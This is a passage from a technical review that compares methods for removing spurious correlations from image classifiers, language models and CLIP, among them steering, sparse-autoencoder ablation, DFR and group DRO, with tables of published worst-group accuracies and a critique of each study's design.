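Delzer and Bender compared P-ClArC, DFR and group DRO with two methods that don't fit neatly into either family.

**RR-ClArC** (right-reason class artifact compensation) finds a direction v for the spurious feature, as P-ClArC does, but uses it to retrain the model:

total loss = usual loss + λ × (v·g)²

Here g is the gradient of the model's output with respect to the activations at a chosen layer, or how much the output changes when each activation changes slightly. The penalty is large if moving the activations along v changes the output. In the toy model from earlier, g is the head's weights, (1, 2), and v is (0, 1), so the penalty is 4λ. Training can reduce it only by shrinking the weight on the background. The penalty can also apply to only some classes, which helps if a feature is spurious for one class but useful for another.

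**Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD)** makes new training images that break the correlation:

1. Train an image generator on the same biased data as the classifier.
2. Use it to change each image slightly, until the classifier changes its answer.
3. Ask a teacher, such as a human expert, whether the true class has changed as well.
4. If it hasn't, add the new image to the training data with its original label, and retrain.

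Suppose a classifier has learned to detect smiles from a bold watermark. The generator can change the classifier's prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling" by making the watermark bolder. The teacher sees that the face still isn't smiling, so the method adds this image of an unsmiling face with a bold watermark to the training data, which lacked such images. CFKD needs no group labels, but someone has to judge the generated images.

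### Eight training images per rare group

Delzer and Bender chose conditions that they consider typical of medicine, with little data and a very strong correlation. They used five datasets:

| Dataset | Core feature | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Smile | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Hair colour | Gender |
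| Camelyon17 | Cancer in a tissue sample | Colour tint from the hospital's equipment |
| Follicles | Layers of cells around an egg | Size of the follicle |

Every dataset except Follicles comes in two versions, each with 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, 98% of each class has the usual value of the spurious feature, which leaves two rare groups. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly between the feature's values, and only the other class has a rare group. Every rare group has 8 training images and 2 validation images. Follicles is a real medical dataset with its natural imbalance, and its smallest group has 93 training images.

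Delzer and Bender trained one ResNet-18 from random weights for each of the nine versions and applied every repair to that same model. These are the worst-group accuracies when the methods that need group labels were given the true ones. The last row is the plain average of the nine, which Delzer and Bender don't report.

| Dataset version | No repair | P-ClArC | DFR | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
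|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 37.3% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 53.6% | 88.3% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 63.0% | 50.0% | 58.8% | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 27.6% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 42.7% | 65.4% | 84.4% |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2% | 38.8% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6% | 55.8% | 41.8% | 43.0% | 66.1% | 67.9% |
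| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2% | 62.6% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1% | 65.3% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 54.9% | 36.2% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 66.7% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Mean | 22.3% | 47.9% | 35.8% | 48.4% | 60.5% | 63.4% |

Delzer and Bender conclude that methods based on explaining the model generally beat the others. This doesn't show that steering beats retraining, because RR-ClArC and CFKD, which have the best averages, both change the model's weights. P-ClArC, the only method here that edits activations, beat DFR on seven of the nine versions but did no better than group DRO on the worst groups.

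P-ClArC has a higher average group accuracy than group DRO over the nine versions, at 75% compared with 71%. On Symmetric Squares, for example, group DRO had the higher worst-group accuracy, 50.3% compared with 37.3%, but its average group accuracy was 61.3%, compared with 78.6% for P-ClArC. Group DRO had improved accuracy on the rare groups partly by lowering accuracy on the common ones.

### Whom the design favoured

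The P-ClArC results combine an edit with retraining. After inserting the projection, Delzer and Bender fine-tuned all the layers that follow it. For Squares, the best position was right after the first convolutional layer, so fine-tuning could change almost the whole network. We can't tell how much of the gain came from removing the feature without a test of the same fine-tuning without the projection.

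The design put P-ClArC at a disadvantage because Anders and colleagues intended the method for artifacts that appear in only one class. Here the spurious feature occurs in both classes, and in several datasets it varies continuously.

DFR was at the greatest disadvantage. It is supposed to use held-out data, but Delzer and Bender gave it a balanced subset of the training images so that every method would have the same data. On datasets other than Follicles, this subset had 32 images, and in most cases the model already classified all of them correctly. The loss was then close to zero, so fine-tuning barely changed the head. On Follicles, DFR had 372 images, of which the model initially classified 81.6% correctly, and it achieved the best worst-group accuracy of any method. Delzer and Bender also fine-tuned the existing head without regularization, while Kirichenko and colleagues trained a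 new head with regularization.

Group DRO had a similar problem. It normally replaces standard training, but here it started from a model that had already fitted most of its training images, so there was little loss left to reduce. It might have done better if it had been used to train the network from the start, though having only eight examples per rare group would still have severely limited it.

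CFKD had an advantage over the others because its teacher, standing in for a human expert, was a network trained on a balanced version of the same task. This substitution is reasonable if experts can easily judge the generated images, but anyone who already had such a network could use it directly. Bender also co-invented CFKD, so replication by others would be useful.

The comparison between CFKD and DFR is still informative because both changed only the last layer. On symmetric Squares, CFKD reached 88.3% and DFR reached 4.8%. The original backbone must therefore have contained enough information about the small square, and DFR lacked suitable data. This result counts against Delzer and Bender's suggestion that a new head may not be enough on Squares, where the simple features may separate better in earlier layers.

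### How much of the ranking is chance?

Delzer and Bender chose settings for most of the methods by average group accuracy on the validation images. When a rare group has only two validation images, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a poor model can easily score well. This matters most for P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, which have many settings to search. On Follicles, for example, the validation results led them to choose a P-ClArC direction from classifier weights, which gave an average group accuracy of 76.6% on test images. A pattern vector with otherwise identical settings would have given 81.1%.

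They also repeated the tests with estimated group labels. They got these from spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which clusters images by what drove the model's answers, and then picked out the clusters by eye. It gave usable labels for only five of the nine versions. The averages for those five are:

| Labels | P-ClArC | DFR | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 52.0% | 44.0% | 51.2% | 57.8% | 64.1% |
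| Estimated | 41.1% | 38.6% | 48.7% | 48.4% | 64.1% |

The methods that rely on a direction lost the most, and RR-ClArC's lead over group DRO disappeared. A few wrong labels can badly distort both a direction estimated from eight images and the choice of settings.

However, only noise can explain some of the changes. On symmetric Squares, the estimated labels were almost perfect, yet RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy went from 53.6% to 75.2%. On symmetric CelebA Smiling, group DRO improved from 4.8% to 40.8%, even though only 20% of the images in one supposedly rare group belonged there. If chance can move a single result by 20 points or more, the 3-point difference between the averages of CFKD and RR-ClArC doesn't show that either is better. The gap between CFKD and DFR is more believable, since CFKD did better on seven of the nine versions, often by a wide margin.

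### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how many labelled examples DFR had. It did badly with 8 reused images per group and on ISIC with 25 new ones, but improved greatly with more. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network from random weights to sort handwritten digits into five classes, each with its own colour in the training data. When colour and class were perfectly correlated, worst-group accuracy was 0%. Fitting a new head to held-out digits in random colours raised it to 77.3%. The held-out digits were a tenth of the dataset, far more than the 32 images DFR had on Squares.

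Removal also did better than DFR on one dataset in a more recent comparison. In *CHOQOLATE*, Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026) built classifiers whose only inputs are scores for how well an image matches each phrase on a list. The scores come from CLIP, a model trained on images and text. They repaired a trained classifier by setting every weight that involves a spurious phrase to zero, which requires knowing which phrases are spurious but needs no group labels.

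On Waterbirds, removal raised worst-group accuracy from 46.5% to 68.3%, compared with 67.3% for group DRO and 53.2% for DFR. On CelebA, removal reached 37.8%, about the same as DFR (37.9%) but below group DRO (47.2%). The error ranges for removal were about 10 points on Waterbirds and 12 on CelebA, so only the larger differences are informative.

Starting models also differ a great deal between studies, as the worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds show:

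| Study | Classifier | Standard training | Removal | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Vision transformer | 62.5% | 84.0% | not tested |
| Ahsan and colleagues, 200 labels per group | ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Ahsan and colleagues, 200 labels per group | AlexNet | 20.2% | 50.3% | 57.0% |
| Kazmierczak and colleagues | CLIP phrase scores | 46.5% | 68.3% | 53.2% |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 74.9% | not tested | 92.9% |

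No removal method in these comparisons got above 84.0% on Waterbirds, while well-tuned DFR and group DRO both exceeded 91%. That is a good reason to try retraining first if enough group labels are available. It doesn't prove that retraining is better, because none of these studies tested removal on a starting model as strong as the one Kirichenko and colleagues used.

A weak starting model can also make a repair look better than it is. Muting added 30.1 points to AlexNet on Waterbirds and 15.7 to the ResNet-50, but the repaired AlexNet was far less accurate than the repaired ResNet-50. Architecture therefore affects both how much there is to repair and how easily a method can isolate the spurious feature.

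Steering results also depend on which layer is edited, a choice that last-layer retraining avoids. Gupta and colleagues gained 7.5 points on Waterbirds by using separate directions at every layer instead of a single one, but the same change lost them 28.7 points on UTKFace. Ahsan and colleagues edited only the final representation, and an earlier layer might have worked better for AlexNet.

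## How do they compare in language models and image-text models?

Most of the repairs tested on image classifiers need at least a few labelled examples that break the correlation between the label and the spurious feature. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) repaired a text classifier without any such examples. They trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses using Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly.

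DFR can't balance such data, because two of the four groups are empty. The difference in means between men and women doesn't isolate gender either, because it is also the difference between professors and nurses.

### Letting a person choose what to remove

The classifier was a linear head on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model whose own weights stayed fixed. Marks and colleagues tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. They then repaired it with a method they call **SHIFT** (spurious human-interpretable feature trimming):

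1. Use sparse autoencoders at many places in the language model to split its activations into units.
2. Estimate from gradients how much each unit affects the classifier's answers on the training data, and keep the most influential ones.
3. Read the texts that activate each of these units most strongly, and judge whether the unit is relevant to the task.
4. Set the irrelevant units to zero whenever the classifier runs.
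5. Optionally, retrain the head on the original training data.

Step 2 left 67 units, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant. One of those 55 responded to female words in biographies of women. A unit they kept responded to nursing terms such as "RN".

| Classifier | Profession correct | Answer matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
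| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained head | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The third column shows how often the classifier gives the answer that gender alone would suggest, so 50% means the classifier ignores gender. On the worst group, SHIFT closed about three quarters of the gap between the unrepaired classifier and one trained on balanced data. Retraining the head closed almost all of the remaining gap, even though the retraining data still contained only male professors and female nurses.

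This is a better outcome than in the LEACE experiment on biographies, where refitting the head brought back much of the gap between men and women. SHIFT may do better because it removes gender information at many places inside the model, while LEACE removed only what a linear classifier could read from the final representation. The task may also be easier, because a nurse's biography contains many words that indicate the profession.

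Part of the success comes from human knowledge of the task. The concept bottleneck represents each biography only by its similarity to 20 words that the researchers chose, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and trains a new head on those similarities. It reached 67.7% on the worst group without a sparse autoencoder.

The autoencoder helps by providing units that people can understand. Annotators rated the units that mattered for this classifier at 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, compared with 36.0 for individual neurons. Marks and colleagues also tried choosing units automatically, using gender labels on balanced data to find the 55 with the largest effect on predicting gender. This gave a worst-group accuracy of 62.9%, compared with 76.0% from human judgement. Choosing 55 neurons in the same way gave 41.5%.

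The experiment covers one small model and one pair of professions, where units for gender and for work are fairly easy to tell apart. It would be harder to judge whether a unit that responds to a certain skin texture is relevant to diagnosing cancer.

### How much of the retraining gain does ablation recover?

*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes an automated version of SHIFT. It trains a probe on biased data and a second probe to predict the spurious feature. It then sets to zero the n units that contribute most to the second probe, and measures how much the first one improves. Unlike SHIFT, this requires labels for the spurious feature. The result is the **spurious correlation removal (SCR)** score:

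score = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a probe trained on the intended label − accuracy before)

All three accuracies are for the intended label, such as profession. A score of 0 means ablation didn't help, and 1 means it helped as much as training on the intended label. Applying the formula to the overall accuracies in the SHIFT experiment gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86.

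Automated scores are much lower. Chanin (2026) tested a widely used autoencoder for Google's language model Gemma 2 2B in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* The average score over five runs was 0.174 when the test removed 10 units and 0.351 when it removed 500. In the biography example, a score of 0.351 would raise accuracy from 61.9% to about 73%. The comparison with SHIFT is loose because SHIFT worked on a different model and removed units from many layers, while this autoencoder covers only one.

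Chanin advises against using the score to compare autoencoders at all. When the test removed 500 units, scores fell as the autoencoders trained, as though training made them worse. Chanin also built artificial activations from 16,384 known features to check how well each autoencoder recovered them. When the test removed many units, autoencoders that recovered the features better tended to score lower. A low score still means that this ablation recovered little accuracy, but a higher score isn't good evidence that an autoencoder has separated gender from profession more cleanly.

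That makes some recent improvements hard to interpret. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) trains autoencoders so that the direction that detects a unit stays aligned with the direction the unit writes back. This improved scores throughout on Pythia 160M. It also improved them on Gemma 2 2B, except when few units were active at once, where the standard method was slightly better.

The difference in means is a simpler method that may do as well when gender labels are available. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) note in *AbsTopK* that it has beaten sparse autoencoders on practical steering tasks in earlier work. They suggest one cause is that units in most autoencoders can't take negative values, so "male" and "female" need separate units. They report that their version, which allows negative values, matches or beats the difference in means.

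### Biased answers and wrong answers

Worst-group accuracy counts a classifier's wrong answers, such as mistaking a male nurse for a professor. But a language model that writes free text can be biased without giving any wrong answers. Suppose a photograph shows a male doctor and a female doctor, and the model always picks the man when asked which person is the doctor. This bias is visible only over many answers.

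Reducing this kind of social bias doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate. A model that chose job candidates at random would treat every race equally but be useless for hiring. So we can't infer much about worst-group accuracy from results on social bias, even though the fixes for both use the same techniques.

BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, falls between the two. In one question, the police stop a car containing David Li and Timothy Schneider, and the model has to choose who was driving. The text doesn't identify the driver, so the right answer is "Can't answer", and a model that relies on a stereotype gets the question wrong. In half of the questions, the text does give the answer.

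### Steering compared with fine-tuning

In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2026) used BBQ to compare steering with three other repairs on the language model Mistral 7B Instruct. They computed a separate steering vector for each of eight categories, such as age and religion. For each category, they ran the model twice on each of 300 questions, once with a less stereotyped answer and once with a more stereotyped one. The steering vector was the main direction of the differences in activations between the two runs. They added it at layer 13 or 14 and chose its strength using separate validation questions.

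For comparison, they fine-tuned the model on the same BBQ data for three passes with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They also tried prompting the model to be fair and avoid stereotypes, and Self-Debias, in which the model writes several answers and checks each for bias.

Two further tests measured bias on other data. CLEAR-Bias uses prompts designed to provoke biased answers, and StereoSet measures whether a model assigns higher probability to stereotyped sentences than to unstereotyped ones. MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, measured general ability. The figures below for the three bias tests are plain averages of the published category scores. They are out of 100, and higher is better.

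| Test | No repair | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (8 categories) | 52.1 | 61.1 | 58.4 | 65.0 |
| CLEAR-Bias (6 categories) | 68.5 | 73.7 | 70.7 | 76.8 |
| StereoSet (3 categories) | 70.6 | 67.3 | 79.4 | 71.6 |
| MMLU | 50.7 | 34.4 | 27.3 | 46.8 |

Steering beat fine-tuning in 12 of the 17 bias categories and lowered the MMLU score least of the four repairs (with Self-Debias, the score was 41.0). It lost to fine-tuning on all three StereoSet categories, on religion in BBQ and on age in CLEAR-Bias. Religion was its weakest category. On BBQ it scored 58.0, below prompting (65.7) and Self-Debias (62.0), although according to the abstract steering improved on both methods "in all cases". On StereoSet it scored 83.5, below the unrepaired model's 87.6.

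The fine-tuning baseline in this study was weak. MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing scores about 25%, and the fine-tuned model scored only 27.3%. Siddique and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on BBQ. They searched for the best layer and strength for steering but describe only one configuration for fine-tuning. Shorter or gentler fine-tuning might have preserved more of the model's ability and reduced bias more reliably. The study therefore shows that steering can beat a badly damaged fine-tuned model, but not that it beats fine-tuning in general.

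The MMLU scores may also reflect more than knowledge. Adding one sentence about fairness to the prompt lowered the score by 16 points. The researchers scored the text the model wrote, so part of the drop could come from responses such as refusals rather than from lost knowledge.

Some of the 12 wins are also very narrow. On socioeconomic status in CLEAR-Bias, for example, steering scored 72.6 and fine-tuning 72.1.

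### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to invite job applicants to an interview. They changed the name on a résumé to suggest a different race or gender and measured the difference in interview rates.

With short prompts, telling the models not to discriminate removed most of the bias. This wasn't enough when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black over White candidates and women over men. This happened with both open models and commercial ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. The models' explanations of their reasoning didn't reveal the bias.

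The researchers then edited activations inside the open models. At every layer they computed the difference in means between, for example, White and Black applicants. They divided each entry by the standard deviation of that activation and scaled the result to a direction u of length 1. The edit is

x′ = x − u(u·x − b)

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' average components along u. This is the same kind of edit as P-ClArC, but with a different target. There is no artifact-free group when the property is race or gender, so the midpoint is a more natural choice, and it would suit Waterbirds for the same reason.

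Deleting the component worked less well. It damaged some models, including Google's Gemma 3, so badly that they could no longer give valid answers. Deletion carries this risk because it sets the component to zero, which is an unusual value for the later layers.

Resetting to the midpoint reduced the difference in interview rates to under 1 percentage point in most cases and under 2.5 in all. MMLU scores fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma 2 and Mistral 24B, and by 1% to 3.7% for the Gemma 3 models. In settings where the models had shown no bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8%.

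The directions came from artificial decision scenarios, but they worked on real résumés. They worked even when the résumé had no name and suggested race only through a college, such as Morehouse College, where most students are Black. Removing names from applications would not have prevented that bias.

Karvonen and Marks compared the edit with prompting, not retraining, so their results don't show whether editing representations works better than retraining. Equal interview rates don't show that the models chose the most suitable candidates, and MMLU doesn't test hiring decisions.

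### Training the edit itself

A fixed steering vector can overcorrect. Suppose a model always picks the man as the doctor, which follows a stereotype, and also as the nurse, which contradicts one. Subtracting the share of answers that contradict the stereotype from the share that follow it gives a gap of 100% for doctors and −100% for nurses. The average is zero, even though the model is completely biased toward picking the man.

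*DSO* (Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) therefore averages the absolute gaps across occupations, which gives 100% in this example. The paper found that existing steering methods reduced the plain average but often made this stricter measure worse, because they pushed answers for some occupations too far in the unstereotyped direction.

Their method, **Direct Steering Optimization (DSO)**, learns the edit from the model's answers instead of computing it from differences in activations. The edit rescales and shifts each activation h:

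h′ = h + λ(a × h + b)

Training sets a and b separately for each activation, with a penalty that keeps most of them near zero. The user sets the strength λ when the model runs. For each question, the model receives a reward of −1 if its answer matches most of its answers for that occupation, and +1 otherwise. If 80% of its answers about doctors follow the stereotype, the average reward is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, the negative of the gap between the two shares. Maximizing the reward therefore minimizes the bias, as long as each occupation has the same number of examples.

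Training in *DSO* used 600 examples, and the number of values it changed was less than 0.005% of the model's parameter count. *DSO* tested models that take both images and text, such as Gemma 3 4B, by showing them two people of different genders with the same occupation. It measured accuracy separately, using pairs of people with different occupations. According to its supplement, moderate edits reduced bias substantially and kept accuracy close to its original level, while strong edits could reduce the model's abilities.

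DSO has features of both steering and retraining. It keeps the model's own weights fixed but trains the parameters a and b. When a linear layer computes h, rescaling that layer's weights and shifting its constant terms could produce the same effect, so DSO is then close to fine-tuning a very small part of the model.

### Image-text models as classifiers

CLIP has one network for images and one for text. They were trained on pictures and captions from the web to produce similar lists of numbers, called embeddings, for a picture and its caption. To classify a bird without any training on Waterbirds, a user compares the photograph's embedding with the embeddings of "a photo of a landbird" and "a photo of a waterbird", and picks the closer one. Researchers call this zero-shot classification.

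The text embeddings act as the head, with one list of weights for each class. Rewriting the prompts or editing their embeddings therefore changes the head, while editing the image embedding is steering. As with any linear removal before the head, deleting the same direction from every image embedding has the same effect as deleting it from the text embeddings. The two are not equivalent when a method edits only some images or edits different images in different ways.

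CLIP was not trained on these benchmarks' biased data, but it can learn similar shortcuts from the web. The version that Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju used, ViT-L/14, has a worst-group accuracy of 73.4% on CelebA and 31.9% on Waterbirds. A ResNet-50 that Kirichenko and colleagues trained in the standard way reached 46.9% on CelebA and 74.9% on Waterbirds, so there is less to correct in CLIP on CelebA and much more on Waterbirds.

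Several methods repair CLIP without training it on the task.

**Orthogonal calibration**, from Chuang and colleagues, uses prompts that mention the spurious feature to find its direction, and removes that direction with a projection.

RoboShot, from Adila and colleagues, uses a language model to predict which features will help or mislead. It then removes the misleading directions from the image embeddings and keeps the helpful ones.

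**TIE**, from Lu, Chai and Wang, moves each image embedding along a direction it computes from a description of the image's background. How it moves an embedding depends on the background, whereas moving every embedding by the same amount would only shift the decision threshold. In the toy model, subtracting 1 from the background number for images on water and adding 1 for images on land makes that number zero for every image and corrects all four groups.

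TIE requires a background label for every image. A variant called TIE* uses the background CLIP predicts instead, which is risky because the prediction can be wrong. If CLIP mistakes the land behind a waterbird for water, the toy representation changes from (1, −1) to (1, −2) and the score falls from −1 to −3.

### DIAL step by step

Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced **DIAL** (disentangle, identify, and label-free removal). It edits image embeddings and needs no class labels or background labels. On CelebA, where the user supplies only the words "male" and "female", it works as follows:

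1. **Flag suspicious images.** Classify all images with CLIP and compute the average embedding of each predicted class. Images affected by a shortcut tend to lie far from the average of their true class. DIAL uses these averages, together with a check of each image's nearest neighbours, to decide which images to repair.
2. **Split the embeddings** into units with a sparse autoencoder that has already been trained on other images.
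3. **Find the units for gender.** Use CLIP to divide the images into those that match "a photo of a male" and those that don't, and compute a score for each unit (below). Repeat for "female".
4. **Select units.** Starting from the largest scores, keep enough units to account for a chosen fraction α of the total, then drop those that align poorly with the others.
5. **Remove their directions** from the flagged images, and classify the results with the original text embeddings.

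The score in step 3 is

(mean activation on matching images − mean activation on the rest) × cos(unit's direction, embedding of the word)

A unit scores highly if it is more active on images of men and its direction also resembles the text embedding for "male". The edit in step 5 is

x′ = x − λQQᵀx

Here x is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the image embedding, the columns of Q are perpendicular directions that together span the selected units' directions, and λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 1 and one unit, this is directional ablation. DIAL also weights the units before computing Q, but multiplying a direction by a positive number doesn't change its span, so the weights only affect which units to drop.

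Removing the directions worked better than Ahsan and colleagues' method of muting the units. Yalavarthi and colleagues suggest that muting leaves the spurious feature in similar units that the search missed. They acknowledge that removing the directions can also damage useful features close to the spurious ones.

A variant called DIAL+ doesn't need the words either. For each flagged image, it finds the units whose removal changes CLIP's prediction, then selects the units found most often.

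### Results without task training

Yalavarthi and colleagues ran DIAL and earlier methods on the same models. The table shows worst-group accuracy with CLIP ViT-L/14 on CelebA and Waterbirds, and with BiomedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, on ISIC.

| Method | Background or gender label for each image | CelebA | Waterbirds | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | No | 73.4% | 31.9% | 42.2% |
| Orthogonal calibration | No | 77.7% | 58.6% | 21.4% |
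| RoboShot | No | 82.6% | 45.2% | 53.3% |
| TIE* | No | 84.6% | 61.6% | 61.1% |
| TIE | Yes | 84.6% | 78.8% | 65.9% |
| DIAL | No | 85.2% | 68.7% | 68.4% |
| DIAL+ | No | 85.2% | 69.2% | 65.5% |

DIAL was the best method on CelebA, but it beat TIE by only 0.6 points. That difference is too small to mean much if the worst group is blond men, who appear in only 180 test images. On Waterbirds, DIAL more than doubled the worst-group accuracy but remained 10 points behind TIE, which had a background label for every image. Yalavarthi and colleagues think backgrounds are harder to remove because a short phrase such as "water background" covers many different scenes.

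The size of the model also matters. With ViT-B/32, a smaller version of CLIP, DIAL raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 41.4% to 52.8%, but RoboShot, orthogonal calibration and both versions of TIE did better. DIAL+ raised it only to 42.3%.

DIAL raised accuracy on a set of chest X-rays of patients with COVID-19 from 44.8% to 48.3%. Those figures match 13 and 14 correct answers out of 29, so the improvement may be one more image classified correctly.

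Yalavarthi and colleagues also tested social bias, using searches for photographs of faces. They divided the most overrepresented group's share of the top 1,000 results by an equal share, then took the logarithm. For gender, this measure fell from 0.30 to 0.11. In a single search with two genders, that would mean the more common gender's share fell from about 67% to 56%.

Some of these methods are "zero-shot" only in a loose sense. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) points out that the public code for TIE uses images from the benchmark's training set to decide how far to move the embeddings. One variant of RoboShot needs a small labelled validation set. DIAL needs neither, but before it can correct any image, it needs a collection of unlabelled images from the task to compute class averages, find units and choose its settings.

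A separate comparison gives less encouraging results for the earlier methods. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, ran RoboShot and TIE* on five image-text models. These are the average worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 36.7% | 75.3% |
| RoboShot | 41.5% | 79.5% |
| TIE* | 38.4% | 69.8% |
| SAGE | 44.9% | 80.6% |

Some failures don't show up in the averages. On AltCLIP, TIE* lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 80.2% to 48.6%. The two studies disagree even on ViT-L/14, where TIE* reached 39.1% on Waterbirds in this study and 61.6% in the comparison by Yalavarthi and colleagues. Yalavarthi and colleagues used a ViT-L/14 trained on the public LAION-2B dataset, and the studies may have used different versions of the model or different prompts.

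SAGE, a method proposed by Ye and colleagues, selects prompts for each image and leaves the image embeddings unchanged. It tries many wordings, such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and keeps those that produce the largest difference between the highest and lowest class scores. It then averages the scores from those prompts. SAGE needs no information about the spurious feature, and it had the best average on both datasets. Choosing better prompts can therefore help as much as some edits to the embeddings.

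### How far is this from retraining?

The comparisons above cover only repairs that involve no training on the task, so they leave out group DRO and DFR on the same CLIP models. ResNet-50 results from earlier studies allow a rough comparison. On CelebA, DIAL reaches 85.2% without using any labels, within 4 points of DFR (88.3%) and group DRO (88.9%). On Waterbirds, its 68.7% is more than 20 points below both.

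Retraining CLIP's final stage would probably do better on Waterbirds, given enough labelled images. TIE's 78.8% suggests that the embeddings contain enough information about the birds to support much better predictions than CLIP makes by default.

Retraining also doesn't have to change the image and text networks. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (Yang, Nushi and colleagues, 2023) describes the spurious feature in words and adds a loss that separates it from the class during fine-tuning. The paper reports that this works even with both of CLIP's networks frozen. To compare the methods directly, researchers could fit a repair of this kind, DFR and DIAL to the same embeddings, varying the number of labelled images from none to several hundred per group.

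## What does each approach cost, and can it be undone?

The work in a repair consists of labelling examples, computing the repair, doing any extra computation each time the model runs, and tuning (searching for settings that work). Steering usually takes little computation, but it can still need a lot of labelling and tuning.

### Labels

*Trajectory-Guided Steering* (2026) corrects the predictions of clinical classifiers as they run, without changing the models' weights. It gives the usual reason for this approach, which is that fixes made during training require retraining the model and often need labels for the spurious feature.

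Methods that repair a model without training often need group labels too. Gupta and colleagues call their steering method "training-free", but it needs a background label for every training image it uses to find a direction. The Waterbirds training set has 1,113 images of waterbirds and 3,682 of landbirds. Choosing the best layer also requires a validation set, with group labels if the aim is to improve worst-group accuracy.

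Collecting 25 labelled images per group can mean looking through many more. Only about 5% of the waterbirds in the training set are on land, so someone would have to check about 500 waterbirds to find 25 on land. Finding 25 landbirds on water would take about another 500 images.

Some methods replace these labels with something easier to obtain. In *Label-Efficient Group Robustness via Out-of-Distribution Concept Curation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues use an image generator to make 100 pictures of water and land scenery. They train a linear classifier on a standard model's representations of these pictures to distinguish water from land, use it to estimate the background of every Waterbirds image, and then run group DRO with the estimated labels. This method, called Concept DRO, reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.8% on Waterbirds, compared with 89.9% for group DRO with true labels.

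Concept DRO saves labelling but requires knowledge of the data. The prompts named the exact scenery in the dataset, such as bamboo and broadleaf trees. With the most generic prompts, worst-group accuracy was 53.1%, below the 62.6% of standard training. Concept DRO also takes at least as much computing time as group DRO.

*ShortcutProbe*, by Zheng, Ye and Zhang, uses only class labels. It finds directions in the representation that lead the head to give the same answer for examples of different classes, then retrains the head so that these directions no longer help it predict the right class. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was 83.4%, compared with 72.2% for a version of DFR that also used only class labels. DFR with group labels reached 88.3% in its original tests.

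On Waterbirds, both methods did well without group labels, at 90.8% and 90.3%. But they used the validation images, which the dataset's creators had made better balanced, so the methods benefited indirectly from knowledge of the groups.

In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) also use only class labels, but they leave the weights unchanged. They split the activations for each class into ten concepts, then compute how the activations of misclassified images would have to change to improve the prediction. If the change usually adds "sea" to waterbirds the model missed and removes it from landbirds the model mistook for waterbirds, "sea" is probably a spurious concept. Suppressing such concepts raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 points on CelebA.

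The method depends partly on labels for the spurious feature. Vitry and colleagues chose the score above which a concept counts as spurious by comparing scores with the known backgrounds in Waterbirds and the known colours in a dataset of digits.

The table shows which labels for the spurious feature each method needs, in addition to any class labels.

| Method | To make the repair | To choose settings |
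|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | All training examples | Held-out set |
| Difference-in-means steering | Training examples from one class | Held-out set |
| DFR | Held-out set | Held-out set |
| JTT and AFR | None | Held-out set |
| Muting autoencoder units | A few dozen images | Little to choose |
| Concept DRO | Text prompts for about 100 generated images | None |
| DIAL | A word for each value of the feature | None |
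| ShortcutProbe | None | None |
| Concept suppression (Vitry and colleagues) | None | Known features, used once to set the cutoff |
| CFKD | None, but someone judges generated images | None |

### Estimating group labels automatically

SpRAy, the clustering method that Delzer and Bender used to estimate group labels, works in three steps:

1. For each image, compute a heatmap of how much each part contributed to the model's answer.
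2. Measure how similar the heatmaps are to each other, and use this to place similar ones close together.
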